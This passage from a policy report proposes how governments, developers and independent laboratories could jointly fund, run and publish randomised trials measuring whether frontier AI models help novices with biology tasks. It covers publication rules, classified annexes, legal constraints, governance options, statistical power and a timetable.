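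A joint programme could require developers to pay into a common fund several years in advance, so that none could withdraw its money after an unwelcome result. If six developers split the cost of the $8 million trial equally, each would pay about $1.3 million. The programme should accept model credits only in addition to cash, because a company that paid in credits could cut off part of the budget along with access to its model. Steady funding would also keep trained staff and laboratories available for the continuing measurement that Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* recommends.

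Nobody who pays for a trial or owns a model in it should be able to block publication of its main result. Governments and developers could have 30 days to object to specific passages that reveal hazardous information, personal data or trade secrets, and an independent panel would rule on each objection. Publishing the number of successes in each group would rarely be hazardous, but the panel might briefly withhold a model's name if naming it would direct attackers to a dangerous model before its developer could fix the problem.

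These rules would go further than the voluntary accord that several AI companies signed with the White House in September. The companies agreed to commission independent external assessments and set up board committees to receive the reports, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). Because the reports would go to the companies' own committees, the public might never learn what the assessors found.

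Some of the reasons for choosing a task will have to stay in a classified annex, but secrecy can weaken oversight. For example, a US executive order on cyber testing gives the director of the National Security Agency authority both to set the secret standard and to decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert can catch mistakes under this arrangement. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as assessors, since they do not depend on developers' money.

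A biological programme could use a secret annex to explain how the trial task relates to real threats, and keep the trial data outside it so that other scientists could check them. Officials with security clearance in the participating governments would read the annex, along with at least one cleared reviewer from outside the agency that wrote it. Developers would see only the parts about their own models. The outside reviewer would state publicly whether the secret evidence supported the published conclusion.

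People in this small field also move between evaluators and developers. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, lead author of the study of novices at computers, worked at Scale AI at the time and joined OpenAI in June 2026, according to Hindustan Times. Nothing suggests the move affected the study, but a joint programme should require researchers to disclose job negotiations as well as current ties. The statisticians should have no financial interest in the companies tested, and could do the main analysis without knowing which company's model each group had used.

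### What the law requires

US federal rules require an ethics board to review most federally funded research with human participants, and usually require a single board for all American sites in a joint study. A privately funded trial may fall outside these rules, and foreign sites need their own approval. Uplift trials teach beginners skills that someone could misuse, so the organisers may want to screen volunteers even when all the materials are harmless. They should tell volunteers what the screening covers and who will see its results.

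Biosafety rules also vary by country. British law requires laboratories to assess the risks of work with genetically modified organisms and to notify the Health and Safety Executive before they first do such work. American institutions that receive federal health research funding for such work need a biosafety committee. Organisers should therefore choose tasks that the site with the strictest rules can approve. Supervisors have to stop a beginner who is about to do something unsafe, and they should record every intervention because the correction may improve the beginner's result.

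Under US export controls, giving controlled technical information to a foreign citizen can count as an export even inside the United States. Basic and applied research that scientists intend to publish is exempt, but the exemption can lapse if they accept publication restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. Giving a sponsor a veto over publication could therefore make it harder to include foreign researchers. Even if the sponsor can only remove hazardous passages, the partners need legal advice before the trial begins. The US government can also restrict access to the AI models. NDTV Profit reports that earlier in 2026 it blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. A similar order could exclude foreign participants at an American site as well as whole sites abroad.

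Competition law generally allows rival companies to develop test methods together. They take a much greater legal risk if they exchange release dates or agree to delay a product. US law reduces the damages a registered joint research venture might face, but it does not make these exchanges or agreements legal. The organisation hosting a trial should collect confidential information from each developer separately, and each developer should make its own release decision. A government should impose any threshold that is meant to bind every company.

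### Three ways to organise the programme

A government-led laboratory can test models before release and base its tasks on secret intelligence about real attackers. AISI already comes close to this. A government can also keep a laboratory open between trials. The main danger is political control. CAISSI's director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, his successor resigned a few months later, and the centre then stopped publishing its research. If a laboratory produced an embarrassing result, a government could remove its director or stop it from publishing.

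In a consortium, a neutral host such as a university would hold the frozen models and coordinate laboratories in several countries. This arrangement is the best way to run a trial with hundreds of participants, and no company has to show its model to a competitor. But companies whose models are being tested may delay decisions or push for tasks that are unlikely to embarrass them. Outside scientists should therefore hold most of the votes, and developers should commit to the whole trial before it starts.

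NIST's AI Consortium is a partial example of a joint programme. NIST says the consortium is restarting a group on chemical and biological security to share measurement methods. Companies, universities and non-profits can join the consortium by signing a research agreement. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* reports that NIST will probably review applications about twice a year and will decide who takes part in separate groups on national security. The biological group has no stated plan to run trials, and foreign governments might not consider NIST neutral because it also houses CAISI.

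Separate studies under common standards can start sooner than a single joint study, and nobody can control them all, so if one government suppressed a result, researchers elsewhere could still publish theirs. Different laboratories might also choose different tasks, which would show whether AI's effect depended on the task. The main weakness is that small studies easily miss real effects. If AI doubled beginners' success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, and 16 laboratories each ran a trial with 20 people per group, each trial would have less than a 10% chance of detecting the increase. On average, only about one of the 16 would detect it.

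To get a statistically significant result, that laboratory would need at least four more successes with AI than without, a gap of 20 percentage points. The true gap is only 6.6 points, so if laboratories published only significant results, readers would think the effect was about three times its real size. Requiring every study to register in advance and report its results would reduce this problem, but the studies would still need similar tasks and methods before anyone could combine their results.

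A consortium should run the large laboratory trials, with governments supplying threat information, early access and part of the money. Independent groups could run the capability tests and reanalyse the trial data. This arrangement would be harder to administer than a single government laboratory, but it would also make it harder for any one government or developer to suppress a result.

### From a new model to a decision

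The timetable below assumes the consortium has already chosen its tasks and decision rule, obtained approval at 16 sites and built a list of volunteers. Nobody has yet run the whole cycle.

| Stage | Who does it | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provide a frozen, unfiltered version and record its configuration | Developer, with checks by the host | 1 week | Estimate |
| Test capabilities and safeguards | Government institutes and groups such as SecureBio | 2 weeks | Estimate |
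| Decide on interim safeguards and whether to run a trial | Developer decides on safeguards; independent panel decides on the trial | 1 week | Estimate |
| Invite volunteers, test their prior skills and assign them to groups | Host and sites | 4 weeks | Estimate |
| Run the laboratory trial | Groups such as Active Site and university laboratories | 8 weeks | Length of Active Site's trial |
| Score the samples and analyse the results | Central laboratory and independent statisticians | 6 weeks | Estimate |
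| Rule on objections to publication and complete the classified annex | Independent panel and cleared officials | 4 weeks | Estimate, based on the proposed 30-day limit |
| Publish the result and make the final decision | Host publishes; developer or regulator decides | 2 weeks | Estimate |

The whole cycle would take 28 weeks, but the six weeks allowed for scoring and analysis are optimistic. RAND published its cyber results about four months after the trial ended, and Active Site took nearly six months. At RAND's pace, the cycle would take about eight months. The statisticians could save time by writing their software and testing it on invented data before the trial, and by analysing the main outcome before the notebooks and conversations.

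A developer that keeps control of its model could release it after the first four weeks with strict biological safeguards, then relax or strengthen them when the trial results arrive. The executive order on cyber testing asks developers to give the government up to 30 days of early access. A similar period would cover these first four weeks but not a laboratory trial.

If the early tests show a large advance over the models already available, the developer of an open-weight model should wait for the trial result before publishing the weights. In the meantime, it could offer the model as an online service with safeguards, so that legitimate users would not have to wait more than six months.
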